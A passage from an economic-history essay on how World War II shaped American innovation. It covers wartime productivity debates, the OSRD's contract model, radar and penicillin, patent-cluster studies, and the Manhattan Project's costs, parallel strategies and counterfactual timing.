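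Field notes in his 2025 reply to commentators that Gordon remains sceptical of his findings, although Field took his figures for government-owned factories from a 1969 article by Gordon. Gordon and Robert Krenn concluded in 2010 that the economy had no spare capacity left by 1941, which makes 1941 a fairer starting point for Field than a slump year would have been.

Field also makes an argument in his reply that does not depend on his productivity figures. Even if manufacturers did become more efficient during the war, he says, most of what they learned applied only to particular products, which the country soon stopped making. Rockoff agrees that the methods used to mass-produce Liberty ships were of little use afterwards, but he makes an exception for some wartime research, especially on atomic energy.

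The aircraft industry fits Field's argument less well. By 1948 it had lost about 80 per cent of its 1944 workforce, so much experience must have gone to waste. But it was still around three times as large as in 1938, and it did not go back to building aircraft by hand. Ilzetzki's draft also reports that plants with high wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been short of capacity during the war. This suggests that some benefits of wartime production outlasted the products, though patents are a rough measure of useful invention and the pattern may partly reflect which companies kept getting military contracts.

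Evidence from other military build-ups gives Field some support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded in 1946 that labour productivity in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that manufacturing productivity suffered in the first years after spending rose in the build-ups for Korea, for Vietnam and under Ronald Reagan. These studies mostly concern productivity lost during the changeover, so they are better evidence about the short run than about lasting effects.

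Rockoff wonders whether the war helped indirectly, by making engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. His case study is his own father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board. His father filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year from 1934 to 1941, 0.5 a year during the war and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff could not trace the later patents to anything specific his father had learned in wartime, and thinks the rate rose mainly because the company and its laboratories grew. But he remembers how proud his father was of the war work. Field answers that the same confidence, among political leaders, may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War.

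## Organised wartime research: radar and penicillin

Rockoff doubted that much of what the war factories learned was useful afterwards, but he made an exception for some wartime research. The way the United States organised that research was new. Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Universities relied on companies and on private foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie, and many academics were wary of public money because they thought they would lose their freedom. Gross and Sampat found in *America, Jump-started* (2020) that at the height of the war the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share and nearly twice the Cold War peak.

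### How the OSRD worked

In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush gave President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution and a former dean of engineering at MIT. Roosevelt agreed, and a year later he expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also pay for engineering and medical research.

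*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Bush ran the OSRD. In the First World War the government had taken scientists out of their laboratories. Bush mostly left them in universities and companies and paid for their work through contracts. Each contract named a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. A contract might run for six months, with the understanding that the OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Officials could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing the contract.

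Many of the best ideas, Bush later wrote, came from civilian specialists who met officers with direct knowledge of a problem in the field. Each division had military liaison officers who followed its projects from the first experiments to large orders. This did not always go smoothly. The officers changed jobs often, and the Naval Research Laboratory saw the new organisation as a competitor. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help to win this war, so he put advanced rockets behind the atomic bomb. (The OSRD ran the early atomic research until the army took it over in 1943.)

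Companies objected to the first contracts because the government alone would decide who owned any invention. They were lending their best people at cost, often for work close to their own business, and a competitor might end up with the licence. Several refused to sign. The OSRD then offered a second clause, which gave the company the first right to patent its inventions and gave the government a free licence for military use. The original clause still applied to medical research and to projects where the government had paid for most of the equipment and staff, such as radar at MIT. The second clause gave companies more reason to use their best ideas than Goodrich had in the rubber programme, where it could not keep the benefits of cold rubber.

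The OSRD spent $536 million in all. MIT, Caltech and Harvard received 46 per cent of its research money, and all three had people among its leaders. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that big companies and a few elite universities were getting most of the benefit. Bush's officials had chosen contractors for speed and quality, and expected this criticism.

### Radar

A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. If an echo returns after 100 microseconds, the pulse has travelled 30 kilometres there and back, so the aircraft is 15 kilometres away. Physicists understood this well before the war. The US Navy and Army had both experimented with radar, and Britain had built a chain of radar stations along its coast while still at peace.

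An accurate radar set was difficult to fit into an aircraft because accuracy required a narrow beam, and a narrow beam needs an antenna much wider than the wavelength. Early British airborne sets used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, at which a beam roughly 6 degrees wide would need an antenna 15 metres across. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the antenna would need to be only one metre across. But nobody had a powerful enough source of such short waves, called microwaves, until physicists at the University of Birmingham built the cavity magnetron in early 1940. In this device, electrons circling in a magnetic field set up strong microwaves in the hollows of a copper block.

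That autumn a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard gave the United States a magnetron, along with blueprints and data on other weapons, in exchange for American research. The historian James Phinney Baxter called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The OSRD's predecessor set up a laboratory at MIT to use the device, and named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. MIT had a few scientists who knew about microwaves, and it was close to an airport and the sea for testing.

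Work began on 10 November 1940 with about 20 scientists. By January they were testing radar sets on MIT's roofs, and in February the army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and helped develop more than 100 radar systems. Its leaders had expected to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies had experience making radar, so companies sent engineers to MIT to learn. The laboratory's scientists also went with their designs to factories and to military bases, where they helped train the operators.

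The laboratory cost the OSRD about $100 million. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, so research was a small part of total spending. MIT claimed in 1946 that the laboratory's five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. This claim is more modest than Edie's about science as a whole, but just as hard to check. The fighting in Europe clearly sped up the work. But the laboratory opened 13 months before Pearl Harbor, when the United States was still at peace, so on the American side the threat of war started the project.

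### Penicillin

Penicillin took longer to become useful. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a London bacteriologist, noticed that no bacteria were growing around a mould that had contaminated one of his dishes. He published the finding in 1929 but could not purify the substance, and little happened for ten years. In the 1930s the German company Bayer developed the first sulfa drugs, which showed that a chemical could cure many bacterial infections. According to *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals* (Sampat, 2015), their success helped create interest in penicillin at Oxford University, where Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up with some money from the Rockefeller Foundation.

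In 1940 Florey's team injected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. The next morning, only those four were alive (Gaynes 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). The team then turned its laboratory into a small factory, where "penicillin girls" looked after the mould for £2 a week (American Chemical Society, *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*). In February 1941 the first patient, a policeman with abscesses all over his body, improved within a day, but he died after the penicillin ran out. British drug companies were too busy with war work to make more, so the war held penicillin back in Britain.

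Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States that summer, where a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, helped them. Agriculture was the one field of research that the government already funded well. The laboratory's scientists fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and found a better strain on a mouldy cantaloupe from a market. Drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep, stirred tanks with air bubbled through them instead of in shallow dishes. Sampat reports that yields rose from 4 units per millilitre in 1941 to 900 in 1944.

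American companies already knew how to grow other moulds in large vats. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* gives the example of Pfizer, which had made citric acid this way since 1919, after the First World War disrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit.

The OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them, helped them get round antitrust rules and organised trials that eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. It did little of the research on growing the mould. The War Production Board found equipment and worked with 20 companies to build up production. Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin, WWII and commercial production* gives American output by year. The last column is based on Baxter's estimate of a million units per patient.

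| Year | Output (billion units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | over 6,800 | 6.8 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 133 million |

HistoryNet gives slightly different figures for 1944 and 1945 and says the army was receiving 85 per cent of output by 1944. Output grew about eightyfold in 1944, which is hard to imagine in peacetime. But it also grew nearly twentyfold in the four years after the war, when companies were making penicillin for ordinary customers. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

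Historians disagree about why companies joined the penicillin programme. Quinn (2013), in *Rethinking antibiotic research and development*, says that the programme did not rely on financial incentives. Sampat points to subsidies, technical help and a guaranteed market, which made the work profitable although nobody held a patent on penicillin itself. Both may be right about different stages, since companies paid for their own early work and the government helped with equipment and plants once production had to grow quickly.

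The OSRD put much more of its research money into making penicillin synthetically, without mould, but the effort failed. It may even have slowed production, because companies hesitated to build fermentation plants that a synthetic process could make worthless. But the research helped chemists develop modified penicillins in the 1950s.

Other countries at war had the same knowledge but made far less penicillin than the United States. French scientists produced enough for about 30 patients. Germany had penicillin by October 1944, but Allied bombing prevented mass production. In the occupied Netherlands, a yeast company in Delft secretly grew the mould in milk bottles and began selling penicillin in January 1946. The drug would therefore probably have reached patients in the 1940s without the American programme, but in much smaller amounts. The United States had the same military need as these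 countries, but it also had undamaged factories, spare money and companies that could already ferment moulds.

Streptomycin, the next important antibiotic, depended less on the war. A student of Selman Waksman at Rutgers University found it in 1943 by screening soil bacteria, and it was the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis. Several foundations funded Waksman's research, as did the drug company Merck under a 1939 agreement.

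### Where invention grew after the war

To measure what lasted, Gross and Sampat collected the records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts and linked them to American patents from 1930 to 1970. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they worked out what share of its patents in 1941–48 the OSRD had funded. Their main equation is similar to the one Juhász used for French cotton:

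ln P = a + d + β × ln R

P is the number of patents in a cluster in a given year, and R is the OSRD's share. As before, a and d allow for permanent differences between clusters and for changes common to all of them. Gross and Sampat estimate β separately for each year. β was not rising before 1940, as it would have been if the OSRD had chosen places that were already growing faster.

Patenting in the clusters with more OSRD work surged during the war, fell back when it ended and then grew for decades. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their prewar level and by 1965 were at more than ten times that level. Across the country, doubling the OSRD's share was associated with 20 per cent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a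 year than clusters with no OSRD work, though another estimate in the same paper is 60 per cent. The 2023 *American Economic Review* version, also called *America, Jump-Started*, reports that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

The gains came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electronics, so OSRD money strengthened existing clusters but did not create new ones. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, and Gross and Sampat suggest that some research moved from them to better-funded ones. If so, the national gain was smaller than it appears.

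They therefore also compare the United States with other countries. They calculate how much more patenting grew in the United States in technologies with more OSRD work than in those with less, then subtract the same difference abroad. This removes the effects of general war damage in Europe and of any worldwide boom in electronics. By 1970 American patenting in the most heavily funded quarter of technologies had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, names the other countries as Britain and France. The comparison can't fully separate the OSRD's effect from the Cold War's, because the American armed forces kept buying more electronics than anyone else.

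Patents are also an imperfect measure, because many useful inventions are never patented and many patents are worthless. Weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it gives similar results, which slightly reduces this concern.

### Why the growth lasted

The OSRD closed after the war, so something else must have kept these clusters growing. Gross and Sampat checked whether inventors were building on wartime inventions, but most of the extra patents did not cite OSRD patents, and most belonged to companies that had never produced one. They also checked whether continued government funding explained the growth, but the OSRD's effect was about the same in clusters where the government funded many postwar patents as in those where it funded few.

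The remaining explanation was local clustering. Once a place has skilled engineers, suppliers and laboratories in a new field, other firms have a reason to move there, and each arrival makes it more attractive to the next. The patents fit this explanation. Firms already in the cluster patented more, and so did local firms from other fields, firms from other counties and new firms. The largest patent-holder's share of the total fell, so company towns became more varied. Inventors also cited patents from their own cluster more often, but only slightly. These made up about 2 per cent of citations on average, and the increase was roughly 0.3 percentage points.

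This is good evidence that clusters grew, but weaker evidence that they no longer needed the government. Gross and Sampat measure government support mainly by the patents the government funded. A company could therefore look independent if it depended on orders for military electronics but patented inventions it had funded itself.

### Wartime medicine

Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, study the OSRD's medical research. Its roughly 570 contracts cost about $21 million, as much as the United States spent on four hours of military operations. The wartime results were mixed. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds against malaria, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. Chloroquine, a better drug, came too late to replace it during the war.

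After the war, scientists published much more on the subjects the OSRD had funded, especially those that few people had studied before 1940. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies also introduced more new drugs in the funded categories. Gross and Sampat think these increases lasted because the wartime work left behind new techniques, drug candidates and links between companies and universities.

The growth of penicillin research is harder to credit to the contracts than the growth of radar research. There were hardly any papers on penicillin before the war, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the later growth. Once doctors knew that penicillin worked, research on it would surely have grown with or without contracts. Funding did not always lead to lasting growth, either, as research on malaria drugs rose sharply during the war and then fell back.

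### Could peace have paid for it?

These studies measure the effect of research money and of the goals and coordination that came with it. A peacetime government could have provided all three. Like Juhász's study of the blockade, these studies cannot measure effects that the war had equally everywhere.

Before 1940, however, the US government had not done so. American research on malaria in the 1930s was disorganised and short of money. After the war Congress did pay for medical research, and the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has since grown about a thousandfold after inflation. The NIH took over some of the OSRD's open contracts and its method of reviewing proposals. But it copied the OSRD's funding more than its coordination, mostly letting scientists choose their own subjects and leaving companies to turn the results into products.

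Some of the cooperation may have depended on the war itself. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle". An emergency without fighting can also produce some of this effort. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government paid for several vaccines at once, and for factories to make them, before anyone knew which would work. Gross and Sampat think the government could have used an organisation like the OSRD for the pandemic's many other problems.

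None of these studies measures the research that the wartime programme displaced. By October 1941, before the United States was at war, OSRD research already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have discovered. Conant said that the time for basic research was before a crisis, which is close to Nef's worry that war uses up scientific knowledge without replacing it. Bush seems to have shared the concern. In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, he warned against continuing wartime methods in peacetime and asked for public money for basic research under scientists' own control.

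## The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb began as one of the OSRD's research projects, but it soon needed factories that no research agency could build. In 1942 Bush arranged for the US Army to take over construction. By then the basic science was more than three years old, and physicists had published most of it while Europe was still at peace.

### Fission, enriched uranium and plutonium

The nucleus of an atom is made of protons and neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which is slightly lighter.

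In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in Italy in 1934 without realising it, as Gosling (2010) notes in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history.

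When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission causes at least one more on average, a chain reaction follows. A reactor holds the reaction steady and produces heat, while in a bomb the reaction grows until the material blows apart.

Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, so it has to be enriched, which means raising the share of uranium-235. This is very difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238, the main isotope in natural uranium, behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent.

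The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. A reactor can run on natural uranium if it contains a material such as very pure graphite, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. Enriched uranium and plutonium are both fissile materials, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

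### Three years of small grants

It took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides this time into three phases:

| Phase | Dates | US government spending |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | December 1938 – October 1939 | None |
| Weak commitment | October 1939 – September 1942 | $15 million |
| Full commitment | September 1942 – August 1945 | $1.8 billion |

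The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet because of its military uses. But when news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer in California and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard asked them to keep their results secret. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, and by the end of April the New York Times was writing about large fission explosions.

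In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented it on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards bureau.

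The letter did little to speed up the work. The government's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000, and private foundations paid for most of the research in those two years. Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences told Bush that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. A second panel, in July, could not promise any immediate applications.

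Ord lists both Briggs and Bush among the people who held the programme back. This seems fair to Briggs but harsh on Bush, who wanted to support only weapons that could affect the current war. His advisers had told him that an atomic bomb probably wouldn't.

### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

British scientists persuaded him otherwise. In early 1940 Frisch, now in Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from the Nazis, calculated that a uranium-235 bomb could be far smaller than anyone had assumed. They gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist whose department had just built the cavity magnetron for radar. He passed it to a new government committee, which first met that April, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. The committee took its codename, MAUD, from a telegram in which Niels Bohr had sent greetings to Maud Ray Kent,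 his children's former governess. The recipients had mistaken her name for a coded message about atoms.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was feasible, that existing aircraft could carry it and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the committee's influence to its members' high reputation in Washington and their specific plans. Those plans were much too optimistic. The committee thought a plant able to make enough uranium-235 for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, and the first bomb took four years. The American panel that disappointed Bush had been right about the date, but it mattered more that the British had correctly judged a practical bomb to be possible.

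Oliphant flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had responded. He discovered that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists on his own committee. Oliphant then visited Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and Lawrence began campaigning for a bigger programme. Oliphant also talked freely in front of Oppenheimer without realising that Oppenheimer knew nothing about the project. Bush's deputy James Conant complained that this did "not help the cause of secrecy", according to the Nuclear Museum. Szilard said after the war that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

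Oliphant's main achievement was probably to win over Lawrence, whom other American scientists listened to. The popular version of this story gives Oliphant slightly too much credit, because Bush and Conant had received a draft of the MAUD Committee's report in July, before he arrived. Briggs was therefore not keeping it from the people in charge. On 9 October Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production without further approval. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the MAUD Committee the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

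The United States was still at peace at the time of that meeting, so, as with radar, it was responding to the threat of war. Britain was already at war and had done the most convincing work, but it could not spare the resources to build the plants.

### Groves takes over

Funding was easier to get after Pearl Harbor. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and the president replied that time was "very much of the essence". But the army started slowly that summer. The officer in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately.

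On 17 September the army replaced him with Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves moved to obtain the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. Ord dates the phase of full commitment from this point. Gosling describes a more gradual change, in which Roosevelt's approval of $500 million that December followed from decisions going back to 1939.

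The Manhattan Project was named after the army district that ran it, which was first headquartered in New York. It had three main sites: Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The government took the land under wartime powers. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* reports that some farming families had only 30 days to leave and received little compensation, and that Native Americans lost access to their traditional homelands.

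Groves saved time by building before the research was finished. On 1 December 1942, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants, one day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont had warned that mass production by 1945 was unlikely even if the reaction worked. For the main processes, managers skipped the pilot plant, the small trial version that normally comes before a factory. As a result, the full-size plants often broke down when they started up.

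Secrecy also protected the project from ordinary politics. An early estimate put the cost at $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, but the eventual cost was more than ten times that. In peacetime, Congress would have had several chances to cancel the project over such an overrun. Instead, in February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to whatever the War Department needed, without knowing what it was for.

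The army tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. About 140,000 people died in Hiroshima within five months. Ord puts the death toll in Nagasaki at about 60 per cent of Hiroshima's.

### What it cost

Ord puts the programme's total cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, divided as follows:

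| Item | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 60% |
| Hanford | 20% |
| Uranium ore, graphite and other special materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and crew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Ord's figure of $76 million for the bombers is probably too high. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same figure but says its numbers are in 1996 dollars. If so, the bombers cost about $7 million at the time, and the project's total was closer to $1.76 billion. Most estimates above $2 billion include spending after the war.

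Los Alamos and other research took only about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, while nearly three quarters went on building plants and other one-off costs. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that people remember the bomb as a scientific achievement when it was at least as much an industrial one. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

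The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, or about one in 500 American workers. Conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on it in total.

The bomb was affordable for a country at war. The United States spent about $296 billion on the war between 1942 and 1945, or roughly $200 million a day, so the bomb cost about as much as nine days of the war. The armed forces spent nearly three times as much on clothing as the country spent on the bomb.

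Ord's report gives two different figures for the programme's peak share of GDP: about a two-thousandth (0.05 per cent) in one place and 0.4 per cent in another. The second is correct. The whole programme cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, and 51 per cent of the money was spent in 1944:

0.51 × 0.75% = 0.38%

The Congressional Research Service also arrives at 0.4 per cent, although it puts the peak in 1946, when the project was already shrinking.

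The budget understates how much scientific talent the project used. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which documents the project's history, told Ord it estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists had worked on the bomb. Their salaries cost little, but no government could have trained many more top physicists in six years, so the project competed for them with radar and all other work. Crowding out was therefore probably more serious in science than in the economy as a whole.

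### Several routes at once

In 1942 nobody knew how to make fissile material in quantity. Three of the proposed methods separated uranium isotopes. Gaseous diffusion pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly more easily, the electromagnetic method used magnets, and centrifuges spun the gas very fast. The other option was to make plutonium in reactors. That May, Conant and the programme's leaders could not tell which method would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them.

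To illustrate the reasoning with made-up odds, suppose three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. A fourth method would raise this to about 94 per cent and a fifth to about 97 per cent, so each addition helps less than the one before.

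Trying the methods one after another gives the same 87.5 per cent chance of success and costs less on average, because the later methods are needed only if the earlier ones fail. If each method costs $100 million and takes three years, a government that stops at the first success will on average spend $175 million and take five and a quarter years. Running all three together costs $300 million and takes three years, so the extra $125 million pays only for speed. In peacetime this would often be a bad bargain, but in 1942 American leaders thought Germany might get the bomb first.

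This example overstates the odds because real methods can fail for a shared reason. If there were also a 20 per cent chance that no bomb could work, the chance of success would fall to 0.8 × 87.5 = 70 per cent, and adding more methods could not raise it above 80 per cent.

### Nelson's analysis

The economist Richard Nelson published the best-known analysis of this strategy in 1961. In his example, an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design turns out well and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes and then develop one that turned out well, if any did.

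Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. Adding it gives these averages:

| Strategy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80 million | 66 months |

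In Nelson's example, building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building only one, because the air force is less likely to be stuck with a bad design. But building them one at a time is cheapest, so the example does not show that parallel work saves money in general. Parallel work is worth paying for when delay is expensive.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended pursuing several approaches in parallel when prototypes are cheap compared with the final system. Nelson had used the atomic bomb as an example in earlier work, but it fits this advice imperfectly because Groves went straight to full-size plants without cheap prototypes. In May 1942 planners expected each method to cost about $100 million, but the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million.

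### What the strategy bought and what it missed

The best argument for trying several methods is that the experts were bad at predicting which would succeed. The MAUD Committee had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, the electromagnetic method, centrifuges and thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes by heating one side of a liquid and cooling the other. Three of the four methods it dismissed helped to make the bombs. Scherer notes that American rankings of the methods also changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and that centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941.

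Managers also found a use for enrichment methods that were disappointing on their own. Late in the war they realised that each process worked best at a different stage, so they fed the output of one plant into the next. They used thermal diffusion, which the Uranium Committee had rejected in 1940, as a first step. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that economists had missed the possibility of combining approaches because they assumed that a manager would eventually choose only one.

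In hindsight, pursuing both the uranium and plutonium routes as insurance was expensive. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Groves could not have known this in 1942, and the plutonium bomb turned out to be much harder to design than the uranium one. The army tested a plutonium bomb three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. Ord is impressed that the two routes finished within three days of each other, and takes this as a sign of accurate planning, but he is using the dates of the attacks on Japan.

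The biggest missed opportunity was the centrifuge. The engineering company Westinghouse could not stop its model from vibrating and breaking, and Groves's committee cancelled the work in November 1942. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and only tinkered with it. Hurrying makes this mistake more likely, and a larger budget doesn't fix it. Groves funded several methods but only one version of the centrifuge, and he gave it little time.

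According to Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist Edward Teller believed one bad decision had cost the project more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. He almost certainly meant a decision about the centrifuge. His estimate assumes the centrifuge would have worked in time, which nobody can know.

### After Germany was no longer a threat

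Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but by late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Work at Los Alamos did not slow down, either then or when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. People usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said he had joined only to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He also recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he asked colleagues why they were staying, many said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers.

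Momentum explains part of this. The project had spent more than half its money by the end of 1944, mostly on plants that would be useless if the work stopped. Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. But the war with Japan continued, and American leaders expected heavy casualties in an invasion. They might well have finished the bomb for that reason alone, so the case is weaker evidence of momentum than it first appears.

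Some writers go further and argue that the project was never necessary. Green Left's *We could have been nuke-free* (2019) reports with approval Peter Watson's claim in *Fallout* (2018) that Germany had given up on a bomb in 1942. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. Even if both are right, Roosevelt did not know it in 1942. Ord is puzzled that the Allies did so little to find out. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

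### When would the bomb have come without the war?

Few historians have estimated when an atomic bomb would have been built without the war, and the answer depends mostly on politics. Scientists in several countries understood the chain reaction before September 1939, and somebody would probably have built a reactor within a few years as a potential source of power for cities and ships. Any large reactor running on natural uranium makes some plutonium, so the possibility of a bomb could not have stayed hidden for long.

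The American government spent about $5 million a year on a bomb in the phase of weak commitment. Hanford, Los Alamos and the other research together cost about $530 million, so even a programme that made only plutonium would have taken more than a century at that rate. In peacetime, some government would have had to decide to spend far more without knowing whether a bomb would work, and the first few overruns might have ended the project. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the losers. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a commentator's essay, argues that even during the war Washington would have rejected such an expensive idea if it had not promised to help defeat Germany.

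Later bombs give a rough idea of the pace in peacetime. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain is the most useful comparison. It needed seven years after Hiroshima, even though its scientists had worked at the American sites and everyone knew that a bomb was possible. A country starting with neither advantage would probably have taken longer. But a slower programme might have developed the cheaper centrifuge first, though the teams that did so were working during the Cold War.

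The 1950s therefore seem the most likely decade for a first bomb without the Second World War, which would mean the war brought it forward by five to fifteen years. This is only a guess, and it assumes the great powers would still have feared one another. In a calmer world the delay could have been much longer. If Hitler had never come to power, Frisch, Peierls and Meitner would have had no reason to flee, and the first country to take the idea seriously might not have been Britain or the United States.

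## The other wartime bomb programmes

The United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union all had atomic programmes during the Second World War, but only the United States had built a bomb by the time it ended. Ord calls the five efforts "something of a natural experiment". The experiment is rough, because the countries differed in much more than how the war was going for them. But all five were at war, so war alone cannot explain why only the United States succeeded.

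### Germany's early start

In April 1939, three months before Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, German officials brought together a group of physicists who became known as the Uranium Club. The group nearly ended when the army, preparing to invade Poland, called up many physicists, according to Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In September the Army Ordnance Office took over the project and had them released from military service.

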